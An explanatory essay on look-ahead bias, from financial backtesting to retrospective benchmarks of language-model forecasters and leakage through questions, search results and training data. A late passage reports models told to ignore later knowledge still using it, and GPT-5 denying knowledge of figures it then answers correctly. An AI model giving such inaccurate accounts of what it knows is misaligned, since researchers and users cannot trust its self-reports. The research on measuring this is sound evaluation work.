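# Look-ahead bias in backtests and in retrospective tests of AI forecasters

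## What look-ahead bias is and how finance guards against it

Look-ahead bias occurs when a test on past data uses information that nobody had at the date of the simulated decision. It usually makes the method look better than it would have been in use. Economists and investment researchers have dealt with it for decades because they test their methods on historical data. In the past few years it has also become a problem for people who build forecasting systems from large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and want to know how well those systems predict elections, wars or company results.

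In a backtest, researchers run a trading strategy or a forecaster on past cases as if the outcomes were still unknown. Each case has an as-of date, the past date on which the forecast is supposedly made, and the strategy or forecaster may use only information that was public by then. In a live test, researchers instead record forecasts before the outcomes exist and score them afterwards. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) regard the live test as the ideal, but it can take months or years, so most researchers use backtests.

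### An invented example

Suppose a company closes its books on 31 December and publishes its accounts on 28 March. The accounts show earnings of $10 a share, up from $5 the year before. The share costs $100 on 1 January, jumps to $115 on the morning after publication and stands at $116 at the end of April. A researcher wants to test the strategy of buying any share that costs less than 12 times its annual earnings and selling it at the end of April.

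The researcher's database dates the $10 earnings figure 31 December, the end of the year it covers. On 1 January the simulated trader sees a share at 10 times earnings, buys it for $100 and later sells it for $116, a gain of 16%. A real trader following the rule would not have bought the share that day, because the latest published figure was still $5 and the share cost 20 times earnings. The first purchase possible under the rule was on 29 March, at $115, for a gain of under 1%. The same error affects every company in the test, so the simulated trader keeps buying companies that are about to report good news and avoiding those about to report bad news, which makes the rule appear far more profitable than it is.

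### Reporting lags and point-in-time data

This mistake is easy to make with any database that files accounts under the period they describe. Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, checked whether it mattered for COMPUSTAT, the standard database of American company accounts. They chose portfolios from the ordinary COMPUSTAT files and from a second database free of both look-ahead bias and bias in the selection of companies. The returns differed significantly, and the two databases led to different conclusions about a specific hypothesis on accounts and prices.

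The simplest remedy is a reporting lag, in which the researcher assumes that accounts became public a fixed time after the year-end. Fama and French (1992), in *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns*, used accounts for fiscal years ending in 1980, for example, only to explain returns from July 1981 onwards, a gap of at least six months. Earlier studies had often assumed a three-month lag, because companies had to file their annual reports within 90 days. But on average 19.8% of companies missed that deadline. Of the companies with a December year-end that met it, more than 40% filed on 31 March, and their reports became public only in April. A backtest with a three-month lag would therefore have used those accounts before they were public.

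A six-month lag is crude but errs on the safe side. In the invented example, the trader would have to wait until July to use accounts that anyone could read in March, so the test might understate what the rule could earn. A lag cannot undo later changes to the figures themselves. Enron restated several years of earnings, and Paleka and colleagues point out that many data repositories no longer carry the original numbers. In a backtest that uses those repositories, the trader sees the restated earnings, however long the lag.

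This requires point-in-time data, which are stored as they stood on each past date, without later corrections. *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (2015), a paper from the financial data vendor S&P Capital IQ, defines such data by when people learned a figure and which figure they learned. Lagging the data only approximates when people learned a figure, and it doesn't recover the original figure if it was later corrected.

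### How much do revisions matter?

Economic statistics make a good test case for look-ahead bias because governments publish a first estimate of output or investment within weeks and then revise it for years. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested a monthly index meant to signal where the American economy is heading. Earlier evaluations had used the final, revised index. They used the provisional and partly revised values that forecasters had at the time, and re-estimated their equation as they moved forward. The forecasts became substantially worse. According to Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, the index had helped predict industrial production with final data but gave no help in real time. A simple model that used only past industrial production often did best.

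Revised numbers were perhaps not the only leak. The index's keepers had replaced some of its components over the years, and Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that they had picked the ones that fitted past business cycles. If so, knowledge of later recessions was built into the index itself. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, found little evidence of this in the historical record, though they could not rule it out, and reported that the index does improve real-time forecasts of a broader measure of activity. (Both worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index.)

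Heij and colleagues then got the opposite result on both counts for 1989 to 2009. The index cut the mean squared error of real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10–15% but did not improve forecasts of the broader measure. They thought that a later positive finding by McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Victor Zarnowitz might be due to look-ahead bias, even though the purpose of that work was to avoid it, because most of its models used values from months after the forecast was made. In the comparison by Heij and colleagues, every forecasting method improved considerably when it was given the revised data.

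Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, provided data for tests like these. They used old publications to assemble a snapshot, or "vintage", of the main American statistics for the middle of every quarter since November 1965. Each vintage contains only data published by that date. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* continues the series, with monthly updates. Some statistics were later revised substantially. Business investment grew by 5.7% a year over the five years to the end of 1994 according to the 1995 vintage, but by 2.7% a year according to the 1999 vintage.

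Croushore and Stark tested whether revisions of this size affected the accuracy of forecasts. They fitted a simple model, which predicts output growth from its own last four quarters, to the data available in November 1965 and forecast growth over the following four quarters. They then moved forward one quarter at a time, repeating the exercise with each new vintage up to the late 1990s. Finally, they made the same forecasts using the August 1999 vintage throughout. Over the full period, the later figures did not make the forecasts more accurate: the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, was 2.38 percentage points with the real-time data and 2.40 with the revised data. Over separate five-year stretches the gap was wider, at around 0.2 points.

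This sits oddly beside the leading-index result, but I don't think the two conflict.

The simple model's errors are large compared with the revisions, so using revised data hardly improves its forecasts. The leading index, however, was itself revised, and perhaps partly designed, with later knowledge. Croushore and Stark warned that their result might not hold for other models. A year later, in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Stark and Croushore (2002) reported that measures of forecast error can be "deceptively lower" with the latest data. The size of the bias depends on the method and the period, so researchers have to measure it case by case.

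The direction of look-ahead bias can vary too. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) studied I/B/E/S, a database of "buy", "hold" and "sell" recommendations from brokers' analysts. It compared seven copies of the full database, downloaded between 2000 and 2007, checking each copy against the next over the period both covered. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed. Some brokers had adopted a new rating scale and asked the vendor to restate their old recommendations on it, so the record no longer showed what investors had seen. Far more of the changes came from mistakes in handling the data. For example, all 1,716 "market perform" ratings from one broker disappeared in September 2001 and came back in November 2002.

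For comparison, Ljungqvist and colleagues made a corrected copy by taking the cleaned-up 2007 copy and undoing the restatements that brokers had requested. Compared with this corrected copy, the 2002 copy overstated by 20.5% how far analysts with a good record go on to pick good shares. The 2004 copy understated the returns to analysts' upgrades, with shares rising by 2.30% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected copy. The findings they tested generally kept their direction but changed in size.

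Only the restated ratings are strictly look-ahead bias. The lost records are data corruption, but a researcher with a single download cannot tell the two apart. An old download is not a safe substitute for point-in-time data either, because 10% to 30% of the records in the earlier copies needed correction. Vendors still change their historical data. *Rewriting CRSP History* (2026) examines how a 2022 change to the monthly returns in the most widely used database of American share prices affected published research.

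### Keeping the training data in the past

Even clean data don't prevent look-ahead bias if the researcher tunes and tests a strategy on the same years. In walk-forward testing, which Robert Pardo set out for trading systems in 1992, the researcher fits the strategy on one window of data and tests it on the period just after. For example, the researcher fits a strategy on January to March and tests it in April, then refits it on February to April and tests it in May, and so on. The researcher judges the strategy only by its results in the test months.

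A subtler leak occurs when outcomes take time to unfold. Suppose a model predicts, each day, the return over the next ten days, and the test block runs from day 101 to day 120. The training example for day 95 uses the return over days 96 to 105, so the training data includes information from the first five days of the test block. Purging removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps with the test block, which in this case means the examples for days 91 to 100.

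Some researchers also train on data from after the test block to get more use out of a short history. They then have to purge on that side too, and they add an embargo, leaving out further days after the block because markets may still be reacting to what happened in it. Marcos López de Prado developed this combination in 2017. It removes the direct overlap, but the model is still trained partly on data that no trader had at the time, and only walk-forward testing avoids that.

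### Errors that resemble look-ahead bias

Overfitting by trying many rules can produce an equally false result even when the data are flawless. If a researcher tests 200 worthless trading rules and accepts any that passes at the 5% level, about ten will pass by luck. A live test would reveal the problem, but point-in-time data would not, because each rule relied only on information available at the time.

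Survivorship bias arises when a sample leaves out failures. It is a form of look-ahead bias when the researcher chose the cases using a fact that emerged after the as-of date. For years before 1962, when COMPUSTAT began, its data lean towards big companies that had done well, which is one reason Fama and French started their sample in 1962. A simulated investor choosing among those companies in 1955 would have been very unlikely to pick one that later failed.

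Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overrate how predictable it was. It can lead to look-ahead bias, for instance when a researcher who remembers a banking crisis chooses which warning signs to include in a backtest. But look-ahead bias can also occur without hindsight bias, if a program's data include information that was not available at the time being tested.

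### What a language model changes

A researcher can control what information a conventional forecasting model uses by removing data after the as-of date. This limits both the data used to fit the model and the inputs to the forecast. A language model, however, has already been trained on a large body of text that runs up to its training cutoff, the stated end date of its training data. The researcher now has to control two dates, that of the input and that of the training data, and the second is hidden in the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

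Take a model with a training cutoff in mid-2025 and ask it, with an as-of date of 1 January 2024, about an event in March 2024. The researcher can supply a file of news in which every article really does predate 2024. The training text may still have contained the outcome, and nobody can go through the weights and strike out everything after a given day, as one would delete rows from a table. (Some researchers train dated models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, for this reason.)

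Leakage is the passage of information from after the as-of date into the forecast, and Paleka and colleagues describe three routes for it. The invented company can illustrate them, with an as-of date of 1 January and a forecaster that has to say whether earnings will exceed $8 a share:

- **The question.** Somebody who has seen the March accounts writes the question, and asks about $8 only because earnings came out surprisingly high. The wording or the choice of topic then hints at the answer.
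- **The retrieved documents.** The forecaster searches the web for articles from before January and receives a page that its publisher updated in April, since search engines' date filters are unreliable.
- **The training.** The March accounts, or news reports about them, were in the text on which the developer trained the model.

Measuring how leakage changes a result requires a score, usually the Brier score for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives the earnings question 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the company beats $8, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it falls short. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Researchers average the score over all the questions in a test.

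Suppose a model would average 0.20 on a hundred questions without leakage. If the answers to ten typical questions leak and the model gets a perfect 0 on each, its average falls to 0.18. That 0.02 improvement is the inflation, the part of the backtest score due to leakage. It cannot be detected from the average alone.

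## Choosing the questions and rebuilding the evidence of the time

A backtest starts with a set of questions whose answers are known. The questions usually come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public put probabilities on future events. Paleka and colleagues show that selecting from all questions that were asked before the as-of date and have since resolved can reveal the answers.

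### Questions that could only have resolved one way

Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the answer is known and a researcher building a backtest in 2025 can include the question. If she had still been alive, the question would have stayed open until her 100th birthday in 2026, and the researcher would have left it out. A forecaster given the test's 2025 date can therefore answer "no" with certainty, without any information about her health.

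The same thing happens with any distant deadline. A 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset of questions that resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by then.

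A forecaster that would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.20 would improve by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second if it exploited every such question. For comparison, the best two of the four AI models tested in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) were 0.012 apart. Some distortion remains even if the forecaster doesn't know when the test takes place. A question like "Will this happen before 2036?" almost never resolves early unless the event happens, so a forecaster that overestimates the chance of dramatic events will look better than it is.

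Under Paleka and colleagues' rule, a researcher keeps a question only if they could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. A test run in 2025 would have to exclude the question about the Queen, but one run at the end of 2026 could include it. In practice, this means choosing questions by whether their deadline has passed rather than whether they have resolved. The resulting set is smaller and has few long-range questions.

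### Questions written after the event

Forecasting platforms have a limited number of questions, so some researchers have a language model write more from later news reports. For example, the model reads an article from November and writes a question that somebody could supposedly have asked in October. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset that Dai, Teehan and Ren built this way, is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before someone found the body, so a forecaster can learn that such oddly specific questions tend to resolve "yes".

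Paleka and colleagues tested how well this shortcut works. They took DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 that predates the outcomes, and trained it on earlier questions from the dataset. They gave it no news and balanced the answers so that always saying "yes" would be right half the time. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform, the same method reached only 55% and 59%. The model was probably relying on how the questions had been written, since it had little other information.

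Some researchers balance the answers by adding altered copies of the questions that resolve the other way, but the questions remain far too specific. The wording can also contain the answer outright. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that this was true of over 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight, another news-based dataset, before its developers edited them.

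Survivorship bias can also affect the choice of questions, where it is less visible. If a company shuts down early in 2025, newspapers stop writing about it, so a model that generates questions from the news is unlikely to generate one about the company's revenue in the third quarter of that year. That question was reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer turned out to be zero.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid all this in their benchmark, FABench, by looking for events that were pending on the as-of date, 1 July 2026. Their program takes these events from calendars and news published before that date, and from prediction markets open at the time. For regular statistics, a fixed rule sets the threshold. For example, one question is whether the first estimate of British growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, because that was the first estimate for the previous quarter. The first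 release does not fully follow this design, because the AI agents that wrote some of its questions could see the outcomes.

### Training on resolved questions

Answers can also leak from one question to another when researchers train a forecaster on resolved questions. Suppose a model trains on a question about who will win a presidential election, and later on questions about who will win the party primaries that came before it. Once the model has learned who won the election, it can infer that the same person won their party's primary. Training then rewards the model for remembering, and it may not get better at forecasting.

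To stop training questions from revealing test answers, researchers can train only on questions that resolved before the as-of date of the first test question, much as they would purge data for a trading model. Leakage within the training set is harder to remove. Sorting the questions by date seems to help, because the model trains on questions about the primaries before questions about the election. But by the time it reaches a question about June, it has already learned what happened in May, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead. Paleka and colleagues would like a training method that penalises memorising events, but do not offer one.

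### What date filters let through

A forecaster also needs the news as it stood on the as-of date. Most researchers have used an ordinary search engine with its date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They had a language model write 10 to 20 searches per question and ran them on Google and DuckDuckGo, with results restricted to pages from before the day the question opened. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. The searches produced roughly 100 pages per question, and a language model scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (revealed the answer).

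For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major leakage, and for 41% it returned at least one that revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Leakage was more common for older as-of dates, presumably because the pages had had more time to change. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the as-of date was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

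These percentages depend on the number of pages checked per question. A question counts as leaking if any one of its roughly one hundred pages leaks, so a forecaster that reads only ten would encounter fewer leaks. For the same reason, a few false alarms by the judge would raise the percentages. On 134 pages that people also scored, the judge agreed with them 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

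El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information got through:

- **Updated pages.** For a question from November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile launches. It first appeared in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023.
- **Related content.** The same question brought up an article from 2016 whose text was clean. A list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
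- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question on whether NATO would gain a member before 2024. Checking the date on the page itself would not have caught this.
- **Missing events.** For a question from 2021 on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. It listed no war, so the forecaster could infer that none had happened.

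To test how leakage affects a score, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. The model scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with only leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only pages that contained major leakage or the answer.

The experiment measures how much a model can gain when leaks are present, but not how often they are, so its result is not the average effect of using a date filter. The 93 questions were included because Google had returned a page that revealed the answer. In the leaky condition, the model also saw about five pages per question, all of them leaky, whereas a real search would have mixed them with dozens of harmless ones.

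### Ranking by later relevance

Even if every page is as it was on the as-of date, the choice of search results can reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 brought up an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless you know about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

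A filter that examines pages one at a time cannot detect when later knowledge has influenced their search ranking, because the pages themselves contain none of it. The remedy is to rank them without that knowledge, for example by plain keyword matching or with an older search model, though both may find worse evidence than a modern search engine.

### Filtering by a second model

The easiest fix is to keep the live search engine and have another language model remove pages that contain information from after the forecast date, but some always get through. In an audit of 10,000 filtered search results, *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 137. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that saw 50 results would encounter at least one about half the time, though many leaks would be irrelevant to its question.

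Filters also remove legitimate evidence. The filter in *OracleProto* rejects schedules and speculation about the period after the as-of date, although people could read them at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that filters can also drop a page because it was later updated. If the original version pointed to the wrong answer, it would have misled a forecaster, so dropping the page makes the forecaster look better than it is.

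A filter that is given the answer can do more damage, because it may withhold legitimate forecasts that proved correct. Wang and colleagues cite one that withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the outcome. Their own filter is given neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether the text was public before the as-of date. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When they had the same model recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it found that 14 (0.5%) had passed although they disclosed later information. A recheck by the same model may miss whatever that model tends to overlook.

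A better check is to compare forecasters' scores with filtered web search to their scores with an archive. FABench also has an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before the as-of date, which forecasters can search instead of the web. None of eight models scored more than 1.5 points higher with filtered web search than with the archive on the benchmark's 100-point index, a difference of about 0.012 in Brier score. Some of that gain surely came from legitimate information that the archive lacked. The comparison would miss leakage only if web search were otherwise worse than the archive. The web results still come from a live search engine, which could still rank pages by their later relevance.

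### Frozen pages, searched with today's ranking

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) stores tens of thousands of web pages for each question while the question is still open, so later changes to the pages don't affect the stored copies. The second edition, by Liptay and colleagues, has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 pages each. They began with 1,499 questions and removed those with unclear or possibly wrong outcomes, mismatched dates, or answers that people could have known before the question was asked.

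According to the website of FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, the search tool sends the forecaster's query to a live service that returns Google results. It then discards every page that is not in the store, has a language model write new summaries from the stored text, and passes the remaining results to the forecaster. This removes leakage through page content, but the results still follow Google's current ranking.

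Liptay and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much the ranking matters. They gave four models research summaries compiled from the live web in an earlier test, and also let the same models do their own research in the frozen store. If the ranking leaked a lot, the store should have helped all four. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 with the summaries and 0.143 with the store, GPT-5.4 0.156 and 0.151, and Grok 4.20 0.163 and 0.165. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved markedly, from 0.153 to 0.131, which the researchers attribute to its better research. Research quality differed between the two conditions, so the comparison cannot rule out a small leak, but it shows no sign of a large one.

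For the third edition, which has 2,386 questions from 2026, FutureSearch examined the cases in which Claude Opus 5 most outperformed the other models. Every important source that Claude cited in those cases dated from before the question. This check would catch a page published after the question, but not an older page that ranked highly because of later events.

The main practical drawback is that someone has to collect the pages while each question is open, so researchers cannot build a set for a period nobody recorded. Each set also becomes unusable for models trained on data from after its questions.

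### A fixed archive

With a fixed archive, the ranking no longer depends on a live search engine. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, taken from fixed monthly snapshots. The database checks the date of every item before releasing it. The questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events, so its past prices provide a human forecast for comparison.

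Look-ahead bias can still enter through the choice of questions, though the documents are well protected against it. Ye and colleagues wanted only markets that Reddit had discussed, so they had a language model search the archive for evidence on both sides of each market and score how strongly the posts supported the side that had won. They kept only markets where that support was strong, then picked 216 of them with nearly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes. Wang and colleagues object that this selection favours questions the archive already answers.

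The objection seems right. Most of the selected markets closed after the archive ended, so the forecaster could search essentially the same posts that had been used to select the question. Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models tested, at best from 0.234 to 0.179. Part of that gain may come from leaving out markets where Reddit was wrong or undecided. Even with this selection, the models did worse with the archive than without it on entertainment questions, where they often mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence.

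Balancing the question set between "yes" and "no" answers also uses the outcomes, but has the opposite effect. In the full pool, 83% of resolved markets ended in "no", so it is sensible for a forecaster to lean towards "no". It gets less credit for doing so on a balanced set.

A test that uses a fixed archive does not need this kind of selection. FABench chose its questions without regard to what its news archive contained, and access to the archive alone improved models' forecasts about four fifths as much as access to both the archive and the web. The material missing from the archive was mostly company, regulator and industry pages, so forecasts on technology, health and culture gained most from adding the web. A test restricted to such an archive will tend to understate how well a forecaster could have done at the time.

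### Recording searches while the questions are open

*FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) records both the pages and the ranking. Tao, Li and Fan took 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market, in September 2026. Every two days they sent searches to four commercial search services and stored the results. Once the outcomes are known, any forecaster can work through the stored results in order. All the questions were due to close within 14 days, which also avoids the problem with the Queen's hundredth birthday.

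They then tested whether a date filter could have replaced the recording. For 60 settled questions, they repeated two of the original searches after the event on three of the four services, with each service's filter set to the date of the last recording. The fourth service, Parallel, has no suitable filter. A language model that knew the outcomes looked for leaks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from each set of results.

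| Search results | Results with later information | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The live recording is above zero mainly because some outcomes were already clear when it was made and the judge raised some false alarms. The improvement with Serper, which returns Google's results, was not statistically significant, but the table probably understates Serper's leakage because it uses Tavily's live results for comparison, and Serper's own were worse. Over all 144 settled questions, Gemini scored 0.255 with Serper's live results and 0.218 with Tavily's.

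Unlike El Lahib and colleagues, Tao and colleagues did not pick these questions because they leaked, so the table comes closer to the average effect of a date filter. That effect was large enough that Gemini would have seemed to beat the market with filtered results from Tavily or Exa, when in fact it trailed. Market prices scored 0.176 over the 144 questions. However, 44 of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where a final score or a chart position is easy to find afterwards, so slower political questions might leak less.

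A stricter filter would not solve the problem, because only 36.8% of the documents in the recording had a publication date, and rejecting the undated ones would discard most of the evidence. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date later than the day they were retrieved. These were typically match previews that gave the date of the upcoming match as their own, on pages where the result would later appear.

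Recording search results in advance cost only about $130 for 14,377 requests, but it took 14 days, and the researchers then had to wait for the outcomes. Backtests are meant to avoid that delay. If a collection fails, nobody can reconstruct it later. The forecaster also cannot run its own searches. Tao and colleagues found that where models did much worse than the market, the most common reason was that the recorded results lacked a fact that was public at the time. A researcher would have to make a new recording on new questions to test whether better searches find such facts.

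## Dealing with what the model learned in training

If the model learned the outcome in training, even a perfect archive of old news cannot prevent leakage. Researchers can test only on questions whose outcomes came after the training data, tell the model not to use that information, disguise the text it reads, or train a new model only on older text. These options are listed roughly from least to most expensive.

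### Using only questions from after the training

The simplest approach is to use only questions whose outcomes became known after the model's training cutoff. This requires knowing the cutoff, and the date a developer states is not always reliable.

A model's stated training cutoff can be too early. Developers usually train a language model first on a huge body of text and then on examples of good answers. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people or recent language models write these answers, which may contain later knowledge that is hard to find and remove. If the stated cutoff covers only the first stage, the model may know about later events. For some models, the cutoff date is unclear. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and *LLMs Don't Know What They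 Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the developer has not published one.

The stated cutoff can also be later than a backtest requires. Qian and colleagues built FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about American economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. They asked models to pick the right value for each date and looked for the quarter in which accuracy fell towards the level of guessing. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, it was mid-2021, two and a half years before the stated cutoff.

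An error in this direction only makes the researcher discard some usable questions. But treating the measured date as the new cutoff would be risky, because a model that cannot reproduce the mortgage rate for a particular month may still have learned who won an election that year, which FinDendro does not test.

It is safe to test a model on events after its release date, because the weights of a released model cannot contain anything that happened later. The researcher has to use that exact version, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and has to switch off web search. This rule excludes many usable questions. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 11 months after its stated cutoff, and its training data probably didn't contain the answers to most questions from those months.

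Testing a model only on questions from after its release also leaves the fewest questions for the newest models, which people most want to test. In early December 2026, a model released in September has only about three months of usable questions, none of them long-range. A researcher comparing several models on the same questions can use only those from after the latest model's release.

Such short periods often give inconclusive results. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi and Parvini, 2026) trained a model on news from 2024 and 2025 to predict share prices. The correlation between its daily forecasts and the returns that followed was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters, but 0.020 in a blinded test on January to July 2026. The test result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so seven months of data were not enough to establish whether any signal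 remained.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Older questions would be usable if a model could set aside what it had learned about them. Some researchers therefore add an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". Li and colleagues tested such instructions on nine models, using 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. If the instructions worked, the models should do equally well on both sets.

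They did better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores that existed without it. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

They also asked the models to write out their reasoning, and had GPT-4o check it for references to later events. GPT-4o found none in over 98% of the reasoning, but the gap barely changed. The gap was larger for the three models with extra training in reasoning (0.097) than for the other six (0.067).

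Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect knowledge of the outcome. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires are relatively rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. Readers can't tell from the text whether the low figure reflects knowledge of the outcome or just a sensible judgement about the war.

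#### Leakage or recency?

Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the models also had less background information for the later questions. If a model's training data ends in September 2024, it lacks months of news before an event in mid-2025, but it covers both the run-up to an event in early 2024 and the outcome. The advantage of having more data on the period just before an event is called recency, and it is legitimate when that period lies before the as-of date.

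Li and colleagues argue that leakage explains the gap, partly because Metaculus's forecasters scored about the same on both sets of questions, with 0.232 on the older ones and 0.243 on the later ones. But the human forecasters could read the news up to the day they made their forecasts, so their scores don't show how hard the later questions are for a forecaster whose news stopped months earlier.

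Li and colleagues base their main argument on a comparison of two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put at January 2025 in this comparison, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that came after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 compared with 0.21), so it was not the better forecaster in general.

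This rules out harder questions as the explanation, but not more recent news. DeepSeek's training data may have included the outcomes, but its later cutoff also added about three months of news leading up to them. A model trained on that news but none of the outcomes would also have had an advantage over GPT-5.1.

The timing is better evidence. Each model's score worsened sharply at its own training cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. The benefit of recent information should fade over months, while knowledge of outcomes should stop more abruptly. However, the scores are quarterly averages, which could make a quick fade look abrupt.

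Li and colleagues told both models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, so DeepSeek failed to comply whether it drew on the outcomes or on the news of that autumn. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the gap to measure how inflated the results are in a backtest with a more recent as-of date. Some of the gap would then come from recent information the model was allowed to use, and the size of the gap does not show how much.

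#### Denying knowledge without losing it

This objection applies less to FinDendro because it tests models on exact figures, which are hard to infer from background news. To make guessing harder, Qian and colleagues measured accuracy on only 1,340 facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27% right. GPT-5 got 76% right, though its self-reported knowledge covered only 38% of the full set of 2,226 facts.

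When GPT-5 denied knowing a figure, it still picked the right one 61% of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct. Dropping every question whose answer the model says it knows would therefore not fully clean a backtest. GPT-5 was still 75% accurate on the facts from before its measured cutoff that this filter would leave, compared with 33% on facts from after it.

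Qian and colleagues then told the models to assume it was the last day of the month before the one in question, and to answer as they would have on that date. GPT-5 now claimed to know the outcome in 1% of cases instead of 39%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Accuracy also stayed about the same for GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The instruction mainly changed whether the models called their answers knowledge or predictions.

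Most of the models in these two experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on models released up to September 2026 and found that 44% had largely disappeared. Newer models may be better at ignoring later events when told to, but researchers would have to show this from the accuracy of the answers. Reasoning that doesn't mention later events isn't good evidence, and neither is a model's denial that it knows about them.

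### Removing names and dates from the text

A model can recall what happened to a company only if it recognises the company. In much financial research, the model judges whether a news article is good or bad for the share price, so the researcher can first remove the identifying details from the article. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach and focuses on a method called entity neutering.

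William Mullins, one of the economists who proposed the method, describes it in a seminar abstract. A language model masks terms that point to the company and paraphrases the text, repeating this until a second model can no longer tell which company the text is about. In a sample of over 500,000 news articles rewritten this way, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than by chance. Among articles whose company was not identified, the original and rewritten versions led to the same judgement more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

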